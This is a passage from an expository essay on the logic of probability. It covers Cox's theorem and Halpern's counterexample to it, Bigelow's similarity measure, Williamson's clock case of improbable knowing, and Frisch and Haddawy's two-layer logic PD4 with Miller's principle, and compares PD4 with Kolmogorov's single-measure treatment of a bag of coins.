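In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the functions that von Wright would choose ten years later. He started with a number for how credible one proposition is given another. He assumed that the number for not-p is a function of the number for p, and that the number for "p and q" is a function of the numbers for p and for q given p. His theorem is usually understood to be that any such system of numbers can be rescaled into a probability measure.

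The main step concerns chains. Suppose that Anna can reach the final only through the semi-final, and the semi-final only through the quarter-final. Let z be the degree to which it is credible that she reaches the quarter-final, y the degree for the semi-final given the quarter-final, and x the degree for the final given the semi-final. We can combine y and z first and then bring in x, or combine x and y first and then bring in z. Both routes lead to the credibility of her reaching the final, so

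F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Functions with this property are called associative. Cox proved that if F is associative and smooth enough, it is multiplication on some scale. Von Wright's 2yz is associative because it becomes ordinary multiplication when every value is doubled. Taking the smaller of two numbers is also associative, but it is not smooth enough for Cox's proof because its slope changes abruptly where the two numbers are equal.

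Halpern points out in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that the argument about chains proves the equation only for numbers that occur as degrees in some chain. With finitely many outcomes, only finitely many numbers occur, and the equation can fail for the others. In *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011; conference version 1996), Halpern constructs a finite case in which negation takes x to 1 − x, and F is smooth and increases in each argument when both are positive, but the numbers still cannot be rescaled into probabilities. He first accused Cox of overlooking the gap, but later conceded that Cox explicitly assumed associativity for all numbers. Halpern thinks this makes the theorem no more persuasive, because the assumption is strong.

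One repair, due to the logician Jeff Paris, is to assume that for any three numbers between 0 and 1 there is a chain whose degrees come as close to them as one likes. No finite set of outcomes satisfies this assumption. To handle a finite case, one could add irrelevant events, such as long series of coin tosses, until there are enough degrees, but one must then assume that the enlarged system obeys the same rules. Halpern also notes that every correct version he knows of requires infinitely many degrees.

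Whether possibility comes in degrees matters to anyone who wants to derive probability from modality. Critics of the phrase "equally possible" hold that it does not, and that the only distinctions are between the impossible, the possible and the necessary. Cox's theorem cannot refute them, because its correct versions assume that credibility comes in endlessly fine degrees. But the critics have not shown that degrees of possibility are incoherent. A tank is either empty or not, but a tank that is not empty can be more or less full. In the same way, a thing is either possible or not, and von Wright's measure gives the degree to which a possible thing is possible.

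Von Wright was willing to call the logic of probability a "numerical modal logic", but he called the link with modality purely formal and independent of how one defines either notion, and he did not present his derivation as an analysis of what probability is. In a later passage from 1989, quoted in Shaffer's *Probability and Tempered Modal Eliminativism* (2004), he came closer to Leibniz and asked what a probability on given evidence could be except the degree to which the evidence makes the proposition possible. But he left open whether this was correct.

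Shaffer mainly opposes reducing modality to probability, but also argues that probabilities cannot be reduced to possibilities without loss, because the two do not correspond one-to-one. For example, a fair die and a die with probability 1/2 for six and 1/10 for every other face have the same possible results given the same conditions. Their probabilities differ, so something other than possibility alone must determine the probabilities.

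### Similarity as a source of numbers

In *Semantics of Probability*, Bigelow (1977) treats similarity between worlds as accessibility that comes in degrees, so the more alike two worlds are, the more accessible each is from the other. An ordinary accessibility relation determines whether one proposition makes another necessary. Bigelow also wants to say that one proposition strongly supports another when the second is true in *most* of the worlds where the first is true. When there are infinitely many worlds, "most" requires a measure, which he builds from distances between worlds.

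To find the probability of a proposition at a world i, he considers only the accessible worlds, those within a fixed distance of i. He covers the proposition's truth set with small spheres, each containing the worlds within some radius of a centre. He suggests weighting each sphere by its diameter divided by 1 plus its distance from i, so that nearby spheres count for more. He adds up the weights in the most economical covering, takes the limit as the spheres shrink, and divides by the corresponding total for all the accessible worlds.

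Suppose that every world is accessible from every other, and that worlds differ only in how much a river's level changes overnight, from a fall of one metre to a rise of one metre. The distance between two worlds is the difference between their changes in metres. A rise of more than half a metre takes up a quarter of the range. At a world where the level does not change, Bigelow's weights give such a rise a probability of about 0.21, because the worlds where it happens are relatively far away. At a world where the level rises by half a metre, they give it a probability of about 0.31.

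Bigelow's language has an operator Pₓ for each number x from 0 to 1, and Pₓ(A) is true at the worlds where the probability of A is x. A speaker who states a probability describes the actual world in terms of the worlds that resemble it.

If similarity between worlds includes how things turn out, then whatever happens at a world tends to get a higher probability there, because the worlds where it also happens are closer. A fair coin that is about to land heads would have more than an even chance of heads. To avoid this, the measure of similarity must ignore the result of the toss, which is hard to justify except by saying that the coin is fair.

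Bigelow allows himself to choose a measure of similarity partly because it yields the right probabilities, and admits that doing this too much would leave the theory without content. He also does not know exactly what the distances and weights must be like for the limits to exist. His construction shows how probability could rest on a graded accessibility relation, but the probabilities it yields are only as reliable as the distances used to calculate them.

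### Whose evidence

Bigelow's probabilities depend on what a world is like, while possibility "given the evidence" also depends on which evidence counts. In a case from Hacking (1967), discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mate of a salvage ship miscalculates from an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. A more careful reading of the log would show that the wrecked ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judges that the mate said something false, although nobody knew anything to the contrary. If so, "may" can depend on evidence that people could easily obtain, not only on what they already have.

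Suppose the mate adds that there is a 60% chance of finding the wreck in the bay. If this number depended only on what the crew had worked out so far, he could be right about the 60% but wrong that the wreck may be there, which is hard to accept. Anyone who takes probability to be a degree of possibility therefore has a reason to make possibility and probability relative to the same evidence, whatever that evidence is.

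Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, does this by identifying a person's evidence with everything she knows. R(w) is the set of worlds that are compatible with what she knows at w. She knows p at w when p is true throughout R(w), and the probability of p on her evidence is its probability given R(w):

P_w(p) = P(p ∩ R(w)) / P(R(w)).

The P on the right is a prior distribution, which does not yet take her evidence into account. Williamson does not derive it from anything. Most of his examples have finitely many worlds, all with the same prior probability, so the probability of p is the proportion of worlds in R(w) where p is true. She then knows p exactly when p has probability 1. The equal priors resemble Leibniz's equally possible cases, though Williamson chooses them to keep his examples simple and to avoid suspicion that he has rigged the numbers.

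### Improbable knowing

Williamson argues that a person can know a proposition even when it is almost certain, on her own evidence, that she does not know it.

He imagines someone looking from a distance at a clock with an unmarked face and a single hand. Suppose the hand has twelve possible positions and the viewer can see well enough to place it within one step of its actual position. If the hand points to four, she knows only that it points to three, four or five. The table shows what she would know in each of those three cases.

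| Position of the hand | Positions she cannot rule out | Does she know that it is between three and five? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | two, three, four | No, it could be at two |
| Four | three, four, five | Yes |
| Five | four, five, six | No, it could be at six |

She has this knowledge in only one of the three cases, so if they are equally probable, the probability on her evidence that she has it is 1/3. Worse eyesight lowers this probability. With a margin of two steps, the strongest thing she knows leaves five positions open, and she knows it in only one of them, so the probability is 1/5. With a margin of h steps, it is 1/(2h + 1). If the face had thousands of positions instead of twelve, the same eyesight would correspond to a margin of hundreds of steps, and the probability would be close to 0.

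The case also involves higher-order probability. On the viewer's evidence, "the hand is between three and five" has probability 1. The statement that it has probability 1 is true only when the hand is at four, and so has probability 1/3. She can even know that the probability of her knowing that the hand is between three and five is at most 1/3, because this is true wherever the hand is.

The model idealises by assuming that the viewer knows every logical consequence of what she knows. A viewer who reasoned less well would hardly be better informed about what she knows, since worse reasoning cannot make up for poor eyesight. Denying that evidence is the same as knowledge also makes little difference. As long as her evidence, like her knowledge, leaves several positions open, "I know that it is between three and five" is true at only one of them.

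The fixed margin is a more serious simplification, since nobody knows exactly how good her eyesight is. Suppose that on her evidence the margin has probability 0.6 of being one step, 0.2 of being smaller, and 0.2 of being larger. If it is larger, she does not know that the hand is between three and five. If it is one step, the probability that she knows this is 1/3, as before. Even if she would certainly know it with a smaller margin, the overall probability that she knows is at most 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4. Williamson argues more generally that when the margin is as likely to be smaller as larger, the probability that she knows is no more than 1/2.

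All of this depends on the accessibility relation not being transitive, as with the die that you can read only to within one. If the relation were transitive, every position open at an accessible world would also be open at the actual one. The viewer would then still know, at every world compatible with her evidence, anything she actually knows, so the probability that she knows it would be 1. This happens in the example of the friend who truthfully reports whether the die landed odd or even, where someone who learns that it landed odd also knows that she knows it.

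Philosophers who hold that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it will therefore reject Williamson's model of the clock. For everyone else, a logic of probability on the evidence must allow p to have probability 1 even when it is not certain that p has probability 1. The finite models of Frisch and Haddawy's logic, PD4, are transitive and do not allow this.

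## A first-order logic with a probability operator, step by step

Frisch and Haddawy designed their logic for statements about chances that are themselves uncertain, such as "there is a 30% chance that this coin is fair". In their models, each possible world has two probability distributions, one for each layer of such a statement. A condition linking the two distributions also makes the finite models transitive.

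### Sentences with two layers of probability

The language is first-order logic plus the operator P, which can take a single number or an interval. P[0.2, 0.4](Rain) is true if the probability of rain is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

Frisch and Haddawy explain the logic for sentences with at most two layers of probability operators, and number the operators by layer. P1 is the inner operator and P2 the outer one, so P₀.₈(P₀.₂A ∧ P₀.₃B) becomes P2₀.₈(P1₀.₂A ∧ P1₀.₃B). P1 occurs only inside P2, but P2 can also apply directly to a plain sentence such as "it will rain". The two operators can have different meanings, so P1 might stand for an objective chance and P2 for somebody's degree of belief.

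"Every" and "some" can stand outside both operators, inside both, or between them. Suppose that a trainer has doped one of two horses, that nobody else knows which, and that the doped horse has a 90% chance of winning. For the public, P2₁ ∃x P1₀.₉ Wins(x) is true, because the public is certain that some horse has a 90% chance of winning. But ∃x P2₁ P1₀.₉ Wins(x) is false, because there is no particular horse that the public is certain has a 90% chance.

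### Three constraints on the two layers

The axioms of probability apply to each layer separately, so they would allow a person to give heads a probability of 0.9 while being certain that its chance is 0.1. Frisch and Haddawy consider three constraints that rule this out, from the weakest to the strongest. PR stands for the higher-order probability, pr for the lower-order one, and I for any interval.

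1. Minimal self-knowledge: if PR(pr(A) ∈ I) = 1, then PR(A) ∈ I. If it is certain that the lower-order probability of A lies in an interval, the higher-order probability of A lies in that interval too.
2. Expected value: PR(A) is the average of the possible values of pr(A), each weighted by its higher-order probability.
3. Miller's principle: PR(A | pr(A) ∈ I) ∈ I. Given that the lower-order probability of A lies in an interval, the higher-order probability of A lies in that interval too.

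Miller's principle implies the expected value constraint. Under the principle, the probability of A given that pr(A) is x equals x. If pr(A) has finitely many possible values, averaging over them yields PR(A). The expected value constraint in turn implies minimal self-knowledge, because an average of numbers in an interval also lies in that interval.

The converse implications fail. Williamson's clock satisfies the first constraint but violates the second. When the hand points to four, "the hand is between three and five" has probability 1 on the viewer's evidence. But she cannot rule out that the hand points to three or to five, and in either case the sentence would have probability 2/3. Its average probability over the three positions is therefore 7/9, not 1. Minimal self-knowledge still holds because the hand's actual position is always among those she cannot rule out, so whatever is certain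 about her probabilities is true of them.

A case with two worlds shows that the expected value constraint can hold when Miller's principle fails. Suppose that it rains in one world and stays dry in the other, and that each has a higher-order probability of 1/2. Let the chance of rain be 3/4 in the wet world and 1/4 in the dry one. The average chance is 1/2, as the expected value constraint requires. But someone who learns that the chance is 3/4 can infer that the wet world is actual, so the probability of rain becomes 1, not the 3/4 that Miller's principle requires.

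How strong a constraint to impose depends on what the two probabilities represent. If both represent the beliefs of a person who does not fully know her own mind, minimal self-knowledge is a reasonable requirement, since someone who violates it is certain that her degree of belief lies in a range that does not contain it. If pr represents what she will believe later, Miller's principle is justified only when she changes her beliefs by learning something. For example, a woman who expects to be drunk at midnight, and then to be 95% sure that she can drive safely, has no reason to be 95% sure of it now. Some philosophers have argued that anyone who violates the principle over time can be led to accept bets that together are certain to lose money, but Frisch and Haddawy accept Isaac Levi's reply that these arguments are invalid.

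The principle is more plausible when PR is belief and pr is objective chance, since it then describes how a person should use information about chances. It is also plausible when both are chances. Suppose a random device selects one of several urns, and somebody then draws a ball from it. Given that the selected urn offers a 70% chance of a white ball, the overall chance of a white ball is 70%. Frisch and Haddawy build Miller's principle into their logic, which is why they call it a particularly strong probability logic. The principle works better for urns and coins than for evidence as Williamson understands it.

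### Worlds with two distributions

A model of the logic has five parts:

- W, a set of possible worlds.
- PR1, which gives each world a probability distribution over all the worlds.
- PR2, which gives each world a second distribution of the same kind.
- D, the domain of individuals that "every" and "some" range over.
- F, which fixes what each name and predicate stands for at each world. For "thief", it picks out the individuals who are thieves there.

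The distributions replace the accessibility relation of a Kripke model. If all the worlds share one distribution and there is only one layer, the result is essentially Nilsson's logic.

The domain is the same at every world. This keeps formulas such as "some employee is probably the thief" simple, because we can pick one individual and find the same individual at the other worlds. It also means that "there is a 10% chance that Ann would never have existed" needs a separate predicate for existence.

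Two rules turn the distributions into probabilities of sentences. Prob1_w(A), the first-order probability of A at world w, is the total weight that the PR1 distribution of w gives to the worlds where A is true. The second-order probability is an average of first-order probabilities:

Prob2_w(A) = Σ_v PR2_w(v) × Prob1_v(A).

In words, we find the first-order probability of A at each world v, multiply it by the weight that w's PR2 distribution gives to v, and add the results. If there are infinitely many worlds, the sum may become an integral, and some sets of worlds may have no measure.

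The rules for truth at a world are then:

- Names, predicates, "not", "and", "every" and "some" work as in ordinary first-order logic, with the denotations that F supplies for that world.
- P1_I(A) is true at w when Prob1_w(A) lies in I.
- P2_I(A) is true at w when Prob2_w(A) lies in I.

A single number counts as an interval whose endpoints are equal. We evaluate a nested sentence such as P2₀.₃P1₀.₅(Heads) from the inside out. We first find the worlds where the coin lands heads, then the worlds where heads has first-order probability 0.5, and finally the second-order probability of that second set.

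### The condition that secures Miller's principle

The wet and dry worlds show that these rules do not yet guarantee Miller's principle, so Frisch and Haddawy add what they call the equivalence class constraint. Two worlds belong to the same group when they have the same PR1 distribution, and each world's PR1 distribution must give all its weight to that world's own group. They exempt worlds that together have probability 0, but in a finite model it is simplest to apply the constraint to every world.

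To see why this is enough, let S be the set of worlds where P1_I(A) is true. Worlds in the same group have the same first-order probabilities, so each group lies either wholly inside S or wholly outside it. At a world v inside S, the PR1 distribution gives no weight to anything outside S. The first-order probability of "A and P1_I(A)" at v is therefore just Prob1_v(A), which lies in I. At a world outside S, it is 0. Hence

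Prob2_w(A ∧ P1_I(A)) = the sum of PR2_w(v) × Prob1_v(A) over the worlds v in S,

Prob2_w(P1_I(A)) = the sum of PR2_w(v) over the worlds v in S.

Dividing the first line by the second gives an average of numbers in I, which must also lie in I, and this is Miller's principle. The rain example violates the constraint because its two worlds have different distributions, and so form two groups, but the distribution at the wet world gives the dry world a weight of 1/4.

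Without the group constraint, the expected value constraint can fail too, so dropping the group constraint does not quite leave the weaker logic that Frisch and Haddawy suggest, in which only the expected value constraint holds. If the chance of rain is changed to 0.8 in the wet world and 0.4 in the dry one, and PR2 gives each world a weight of 1/2, then Prob2 of rain is 0.6. The wet world, the only one where the chance of rain is 0.8, also has a second-order probability of 0.6, so the expected chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, not 0.6. The two values differ because the definition of Prob2 averages with the weights from PR2, which can differ from the second-order probabilities of the worlds when the group constraint is absent. A logic of expected values alone would need its own constraint.

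### A coin from a bag

Frisch and Haddawy illustrate the logic with a bag of two double-headed coins, three fair coins and five double-tailed coins. Somebody draws a coin at random and tosses it. Four worlds cover the possible results. The last two columns show the weights that each world's distributions give to w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄, in that order.

| World | Coin and result | PR1 | PR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
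| w₁ | double-headed, heads | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| w₂ | fair, heads | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.5 |
| w₃ | fair, tails | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 |
| w₄ | double-tailed, tails | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.5 |

PR1 gives the chances after somebody has drawn a coin. The worlds w₂ and w₃ have the same distribution and form one group, while w₁ and w₄ each form a group alone. Each distribution assigns probability only to worlds in its own group, as the constraint requires.

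Let H be "the coin lands heads". Its first-order probability is 1 at w₁, 0.5 at w₂ and w₃, and 0 at w₄. The second-order probability at w₁ is therefore

Prob2(H) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35.

The other three worlds give the same answer. Every PR2 distribution gives the double-headed coin a weight of 0.2, the fair coin a total of 0.3 and the double-tailed coin 0.5. The distributions differ only in how they split the 0.3 between w₂ and w₃, which doesn't affect the answer because heads has the same first-order probability at both. Gaifman, whose theory the logic draws on, places the expected value requirement on the second-order distribution itself. Frisch and Haddawy move it into the rule for Prob2, which gives them this freedom in choosing the weights.

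To check Miller's principle, take the condition that the coin is fair, or P1₀.₅(H), which is true at w₂ and w₃. Its second-order probability is 0.3. "The coin lands heads and is fair" is true only at w₂, and its probability is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15. So

Prob2(H | P1₀.₅(H)) = 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5.

The principle also holds for wider intervals. The coin is either double-headed or fair with probability 0.5, and in both cases the chance of heads is at least 0.5. Heads occurs only in these cases, so the probability of heads given that its chance is at least 0.5 is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, which lies between 0.5 and 1.

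The model makes several kinds of sentence true at every world. P2₀.₃P1₀.₅(H) gives the probability that the coin is fair. P2₀.₁₅(H ∧ P1₀.₅(H)) gives the probability that it is fair and lands heads, combining a statement about the toss with one about its chance. The double-headed coin has a probability of 0.2 and always lands heads, so its probability given heads is 0.2/0.35, or 4/7.

### From distributions to accessibility

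In finite models, Frisch and Haddawy identify necessity with probability one, because there they can treat worlds with probability 0 as inaccessible. They turn a probability model into a Kripke model by making two copies of each world, one for each layer. The copies of w₁ are ⟨w₁, 1⟩ and ⟨w₁, 2⟩. Two rules then fix the accessibility relation:

- ⟨v, 1⟩ is accessible from ⟨w, 2⟩ if v has positive second-order probability at w.
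- ⟨v, 1⟩ is accessible from ⟨w, 1⟩ if v has positive first-order probability at w.

The first rule uses the final probability Prob2, not the weights in PR2. In the bag model, PR2 at w₂ gives w₃ a weight of 0, but Prob2 gives it 0.15, because a fair coin that could land heads could also land tails.

The four coin worlds become eight. Every world on level two has access to all four worlds on level one. ⟨w₁, 1⟩ and ⟨w₄, 1⟩ each have access only to themselves, while ⟨w₂, 1⟩ and ⟨w₃, 1⟩ have access to themselves and to each other. Heads is therefore necessary at ⟨w₁, 1⟩, and tails is necessary at ⟨w₄, 1⟩. Since ⟨w₁, 2⟩ has access to both of these worlds, ◇□H and ◇□T are both true at ⟨w₁, 2⟩. In words, possibly the coin will necessarily land heads, and possibly it will necessarily land tails. Both should be true before the draw, when the coin may turn out to be double-headed or double-tailed.

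In KD45 and S5, the two sentences contradict each other. The accessibility relation is Euclidean, so if heads were necessary at one accessible world, it would be true at all of them, and so would tails. The sentences also contradict each other in a probability logic with a single distribution for all worlds, because "heads has probability 1" is then true at every world or at none and cannot itself have probability 0.2. In *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, Halpern (1989) proved that with one distribution the laws of "has probability 1" are exactly those of KD45, or those of S5 if every world has positive probability. Rescher had already connected S5 with probability in 1962, using a logic in which necessity is probability 1.

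The Kripke models from Frisch and Haddawy's logic are serial and transitive. They are serial because the weights in each distribution add up to 1, so at least one world must have a positive weight. For transitivity, suppose v is accessible from w, and u from v. Since v is on level one, u belongs to the same group as v. Any first-order distribution that gives weight to v is the one the whole group shares, so it also gives weight to u. Therefore u is accessible from w.

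Transitivity corresponds to the law □A → □□A, which holds for probability one because of the averaging rule. The second-order probability of A is an average of first-order probabilities, none of which can exceed 1. If the average is 1, every first-order probability with any weight must be 1, so it is certain that A has first-order probability 1, a step that fails for the viewer of the clock.

### How much of D4 the logic captures

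D4 is the weakest modal logic whose models are serial and transitive. Frisch and Haddawy compare it with their own logic by translating modal sentences, replacing every □ with "has probability 1". "Possibly A" then becomes "A has a positive probability". They state that a modal sentence is true at some world of a finite D4 model exactly when its translation is true at some world of a finite probability model. They therefore call their logic PD4, for probabilistic D4.

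Every law of D4 holds for probability one, because if a translation is true in a finite probability model, the original modal sentence is true in the Kripke model built from it, and that Kripke model obeys the laws of D4. The converse conflicts with Miller's principle. An example is the sentence ◇(□A ∧ ¬A), "possibly, A is necessary and yet false".

D4 allows the sentence ◇(□A ∧ ¬A) to be true. Suppose there are three worlds, r, u and v, and A is true only at v. Let u and v be accessible from r, and let only v be accessible from u and from v. This relation is serial and transitive. At u, A is necessary but false, and u is accessible from r, so ◇(□A ∧ ¬A) is true at r.

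The translation means that, with positive probability, A has probability 1 and is false. But by Miller's principle, A has probability 1 given that its lower-order probability is 1, so it then has probability 0 of being false. The translation is therefore false in every model that obeys the principle, and the sentence P2₁(P1₁(A) → A) is true in all of them, although the corresponding modal sentence, □(□A → A), is not a law of D4. For the coins, this means that a coin that is certain to land heads almost surely does.

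Halpern reports a weaker result for Frisch and Haddawy's treatment of nested probabilities, that the D4 axioms are sound (everything they prove is valid) but not necessarily complete (they may not prove everything that is valid). The example above shows that they are incomplete for any finite models that satisfy Miller's principle. PD4 generalises D4 by keeping all its laws and adding numbers to them, but it also has further laws about probability one.

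### More than two layers

Some statements need a third layer. Suppose someone chooses at random between the bag above and a bag of only fair coins, draws a coin from the chosen bag, and tosses it. Before the choice, the probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.425. After the choice it is 0.35 or 0.5, and after the draw it is 1, 0.5 or 0.

For such cases, Frisch and Haddawy planned a sequence of distributions, PR1, PR2, PR3 and so on, with the group constraint holding between each one and the next. The language would still contain only one operator, P, and its distribution would depend on how deeply it is nested. Halpern, who had learned of the plan from Haddawy, objects that Frisch and Haddawy do not explain what these distributions represent.

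In Halpern's own models, each world has one distribution, and P refers to it at every depth of nesting. We can model the bag this way by adding a world w₀ for the time before the draw. The distribution at w₀ gives w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ the probabilities 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5, and the other worlds keep their PR1 distributions. P₀.₃P₀.₅(H) is then true at w₀, and we don't need to number the layers.

Halpern also stated that Miller's principle is valid for such models only if they are uniform, meaning that two worlds have the same distribution whenever one gives the other positive probability. This would again lead to KD45. The model with w₀ is a counterexample, because its worlds satisfy Miller's principle although w₀ and w₁ have different distributions. Halpern later corrected the paper containing this statement in *Errata* (1999).

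### Layers as moments in time

A natural answer to Halpern's question is that the layers are stages of a process. Haddawy (1996), in *A logic of time, chance, and action for representing plans*, calls the system he developed with Frisch a "logic of staged probabilities". They had published a revised version as *Modal logics of higher-order probability* (Haddawy and Frisch, 1988). In the bag example, the stages are before the draw, between the draw and the toss, and after the toss.

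Haddawy (1990), in *Time, Chance, and Action*, attaches a time to each operator, which makes the stages explicit. The worlds become complete histories, and two histories are grouped together at time t if they share the same past up to t. Histories branch only towards the future. □ₜA means that A is inevitable at time t, that is, true in every history that shares the actual past up to t. Pₜ is the chance at time t, which depends only on the past. A sentence can combine the two operators, as in "there is a 50% chance that at noon the train crash will be inevitable". This has the same structure as "possibly, the coin will necessarily land heads", but with a probability in place of "possibly" and a time for each operator.

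Time also supplies a reason for Miller's principle. If the past determines the chances, then the chance of A at a time is its probability given everything that has happened up to that time. Any history up to noon that makes the noon chance of A 0.7 includes everything that has happened up to now, so the present chance of A, given that its noon chance will be 0.7, is also 0.7. Present chances are then averages of the possible future ones. If someone is about to choose at random between a fair coin and one with a 70% chance of heads, and then toss it, the present chance of heads is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6.

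The argument requires later chances to come from earlier ones by conditioning on what happened in between. The formal constraints in the 1990 version require chances to depend only on the past and to make past events certain, but do not connect the chances at different times. *Believing Change and Changing Belief* (Haddawy 1996) adds this connection as an explicit constraint and derives Miller's principle from it.

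The same work has separate operators for belief and chance, and adds a constraint that makes belief follow chance. Miller's principle then also holds for beliefs about present and future chances. With both operators, Haddawy can distinguish causes from mere evidence. Suppose that a coin may have a bias towards heads or towards tails, and that a shiny coin is more likely to have the bias towards heads. Seeing that the coin is shiny raises a person's probability for heads, but not if she already knows the chance of heads. In contrast, learning about a magnet under the table may change her probability for heads even if she knows what the chance was just before somebody switched the magnet on. Haddawy therefore counts B as a cause of A, in a person's opinion, if learning about B would override what she knows about the earlier chance of A. This definition requires nested operators because it puts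 one probability inside another.

### What was still missing

Frisch and Haddawy left two pieces of work for later, one of which was a complete set of rules of inference. They had five sound rules for a simpler language in which P applies only to plain sentences. The proof procedure in *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* begins with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it whenever a rule allows. If two derivations yield different intervals, the probability must lie where they overlap. Stopping at any time gives an interval that is correct but perhaps wider than necessary.

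Nested sentences need further rules, and Miller's principle justifies some of them. If it is at least x probable that the chance of A lies between u and v, then the probability of A is at least xu and at most 1 − x(1 − v). The lower bound is for the case where A never happens when its chance lies outside the interval, and the upper bound is for the case where it always does. So if there is a 50% chance that a coin has a 2/3 bias towards heads, the probability of heads lies between 1/3 and 5/6. If we also know that tails has a probability of at least 0.3, the upper limit for heads falls to 0.7. But a set of valid rules need not be complete. Frisch and Haddawy hoped to adapt proof methods from modal logic, since their models correspond closely to Kripke models.

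PD4 also lacked an operator for conditional probability. The 4/7 probability that a coin which has landed heads is double-headed is a ratio of two probabilities. PD4 can state each of these, but it has no sentence that states the conditional probability directly. Frisch and Haddawy wanted an operator that takes two sentences, as von Wright's "possible given" does. But the ratio is undefined when the condition has probability 0, so a statement about it would then be neither true nor false.

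Haddawy's logic of time expresses conditional probability without a new operator, by allowing comparisons between probabilities. "The probability of A given B is at least 0.9" becomes "the probability of A and B together is at least 0.9 times the probability of B". This sentence always has a truth value, but if B has probability 0, both sides of the comparison are 0 and the sentence is true whatever A is. "Given B, A is at least 90% probable" and "given B, not-A is at least 90% probable" are then both true.

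Frisch and Haddawy suggested treating conditional probability as basic and defining ordinary probability in terms of it, using Popper functions, which give a conditional probability a value even when the condition has probability 0. Some later models include a conditional operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* describes models that group worlds by their probability functions, much as PD4 does, and states a version of Miller's principle for conditional probabilities.

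## Kolmogorov's alternative: one measure and no operator

Frisch and Haddawy's model of the bag of coins has two distributions at every world and an operator for each distribution. A mathematician following Kolmogorov's book would describe the same bag with one measure and no operator, and would get the same numbers.

### Statements about a measure

On the standard view, the logical words are operations on sets. "Not A" is the complement of A, "A and B" is an intersection, and "A or B" is a union. "The probability of A is 0.8" is an equation about the function P. It belongs to the metalanguage and does not pick out a set of outcomes. Similarly, a surveyor can say that a lake covers 80% of a park without having to say where in the park this is true.

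This is enough to explain the coin sentences. "Heads or tails" can have probability 1 when neither "heads" nor "tails" does, because two sets can together cover the sample space when neither covers it alone. The scope examples can be explained the same way. Let Tₓ be the event that employee x is the thief. "Probably, some employee is the thief" means that the union of the ten events has probability above 1/2, and "some employee is probably the thief" means that P(Tₓ) is above 1/2 for at least one x. T is a function that assigns an event to each employee, so the metalanguage does not have to quote any sentence.

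Defenders of the standard view can also point out that the operator depends on the measure. Anyone who understands the rule for when P_I(A) is true can already make the same claim about a given model in the metalanguage.

Nested statements look like a bigger problem. Halpern imagines a weatherman who says that rain is likely but whose predictions are wrong far more often than right. We might therefore give a probability below 1/3 to "the probability of rain is at least 1/2". If both probabilities come from one fixed measure, the inner statement is true at every world or at none, so its probability is 1 or 0. The whole sentence is then true exactly when our own probability of rain is below 1/2, regardless of the weatherman's probability. Halpern similarly proved that, with one measure for all worlds, every sentence built from "it is certain that" is equivalent to one without nested uses of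 the phrase.

The standard remedy is a random variable, a function that assigns a number to each outcome. The weatherman's probability of rain is a random variable because the number he announces varies with the circumstances. "He announces at least 1/2" is then an ordinary event, and we can assign it any probability.

### The bag with one measure

For the bag of coins, the outcomes are the four worlds of Frisch and Haddawy's model. One measure gives w₁ (double-headed, heads) 0.2, w₂ (fair, heads) 0.15, w₃ (fair, tails) 0.15 and w₄ (double-tailed, tails) 0.5. The coin types divide the worlds into three cells, {w₁}, {w₂, w₃} and {w₄}. This division is a partition because every world belongs to exactly one cell.

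Let X be the conditional probability of heads given the cell that contains the actual world. X is 1 at w₁, 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 at w₂ and w₃, and 0 at w₄. "The chance of heads is 0.5" is the event X = 0.5, the set {w₂, w₃}, with probability 0.3. "The coin lands heads and its chance of heads is 0.5" is the set {w₂}, with probability 0.15. The same method works for the other nested sentences that the operator was meant to express.

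| Sentence | With operators | With one measure |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 30% chance that the coin is fair. | P₀.₃P₀.₅(H) | P(X = 0.5) = 0.3 |
| There is a 20% chance that it is cloudy and the chance of rain is 30%. | P₀.₂(Cloudy ∧ P₀.₃(Rain)) | P(Cloudy ∩ {Y = 0.3}) = 0.2, where Y is the chance of rain |
| The public is certain that some horse has a 90% chance of winning. | P₁∃x P₀.₉ Wins(x) | P({Z₁ = 0.9} ∪ {Z₂ = 0.9}) = 1, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two horses' chances |
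| Some horse is such that the public is certain it has a 90% chance. | ∃x P₁P₀.₉ Wins(x) | P(Z₁ = 0.9) = 1 or P(Z₂ = 0.9) = 1 |

Miller's principle is a theorem here, whereas Frisch and Haddawy had to add a special condition to guarantee it. The event that X lies in an interval I is a union of cells. The probability of heads given that union is an average of the probabilities of heads given each cell. Those probabilities all lie in I, so their average does too.

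Frisch and Haddawy's condition has the same effect because its groups, each with a first-order distribution that stays inside the group, form a partition. Take any group C that has positive second-order probability at a world w, and write PR1_C for the distribution that its members share. To find Prob2_w(A ∧ C), the second-order probability that A is true and the actual world is in C, we average first-order probabilities over all the worlds. Worlds outside C contribute nothing, since their distributions give C no weight. Worlds inside C contribute PR1_C(A) each, so

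Prob2_w(A ∧ C) = PR2_w(C) × PR1_C(A).

If A is a tautology, this gives Prob2_w(C) = PR2_w(C). Dividing the one by the other yields

Prob2_w(A | C) = PR1_C(A).

The first-order probability is therefore the second-order probability conditional on the group. Conversely, any finite probability space partitioned into cells of positive probability becomes a model of the logic if we let PR2 be the measure and PR1 the conditional measure for each cell.

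The translation has two limits even here. The modal model gives a group with probability 0 a first-order distribution, but the measure does not determine one for it. Prob2 is the same at every world in the bag model, but in other models it may differ between worlds, and a single measure then describes the model only from the standpoint of one world.

### Kyburg's reduction and the reply

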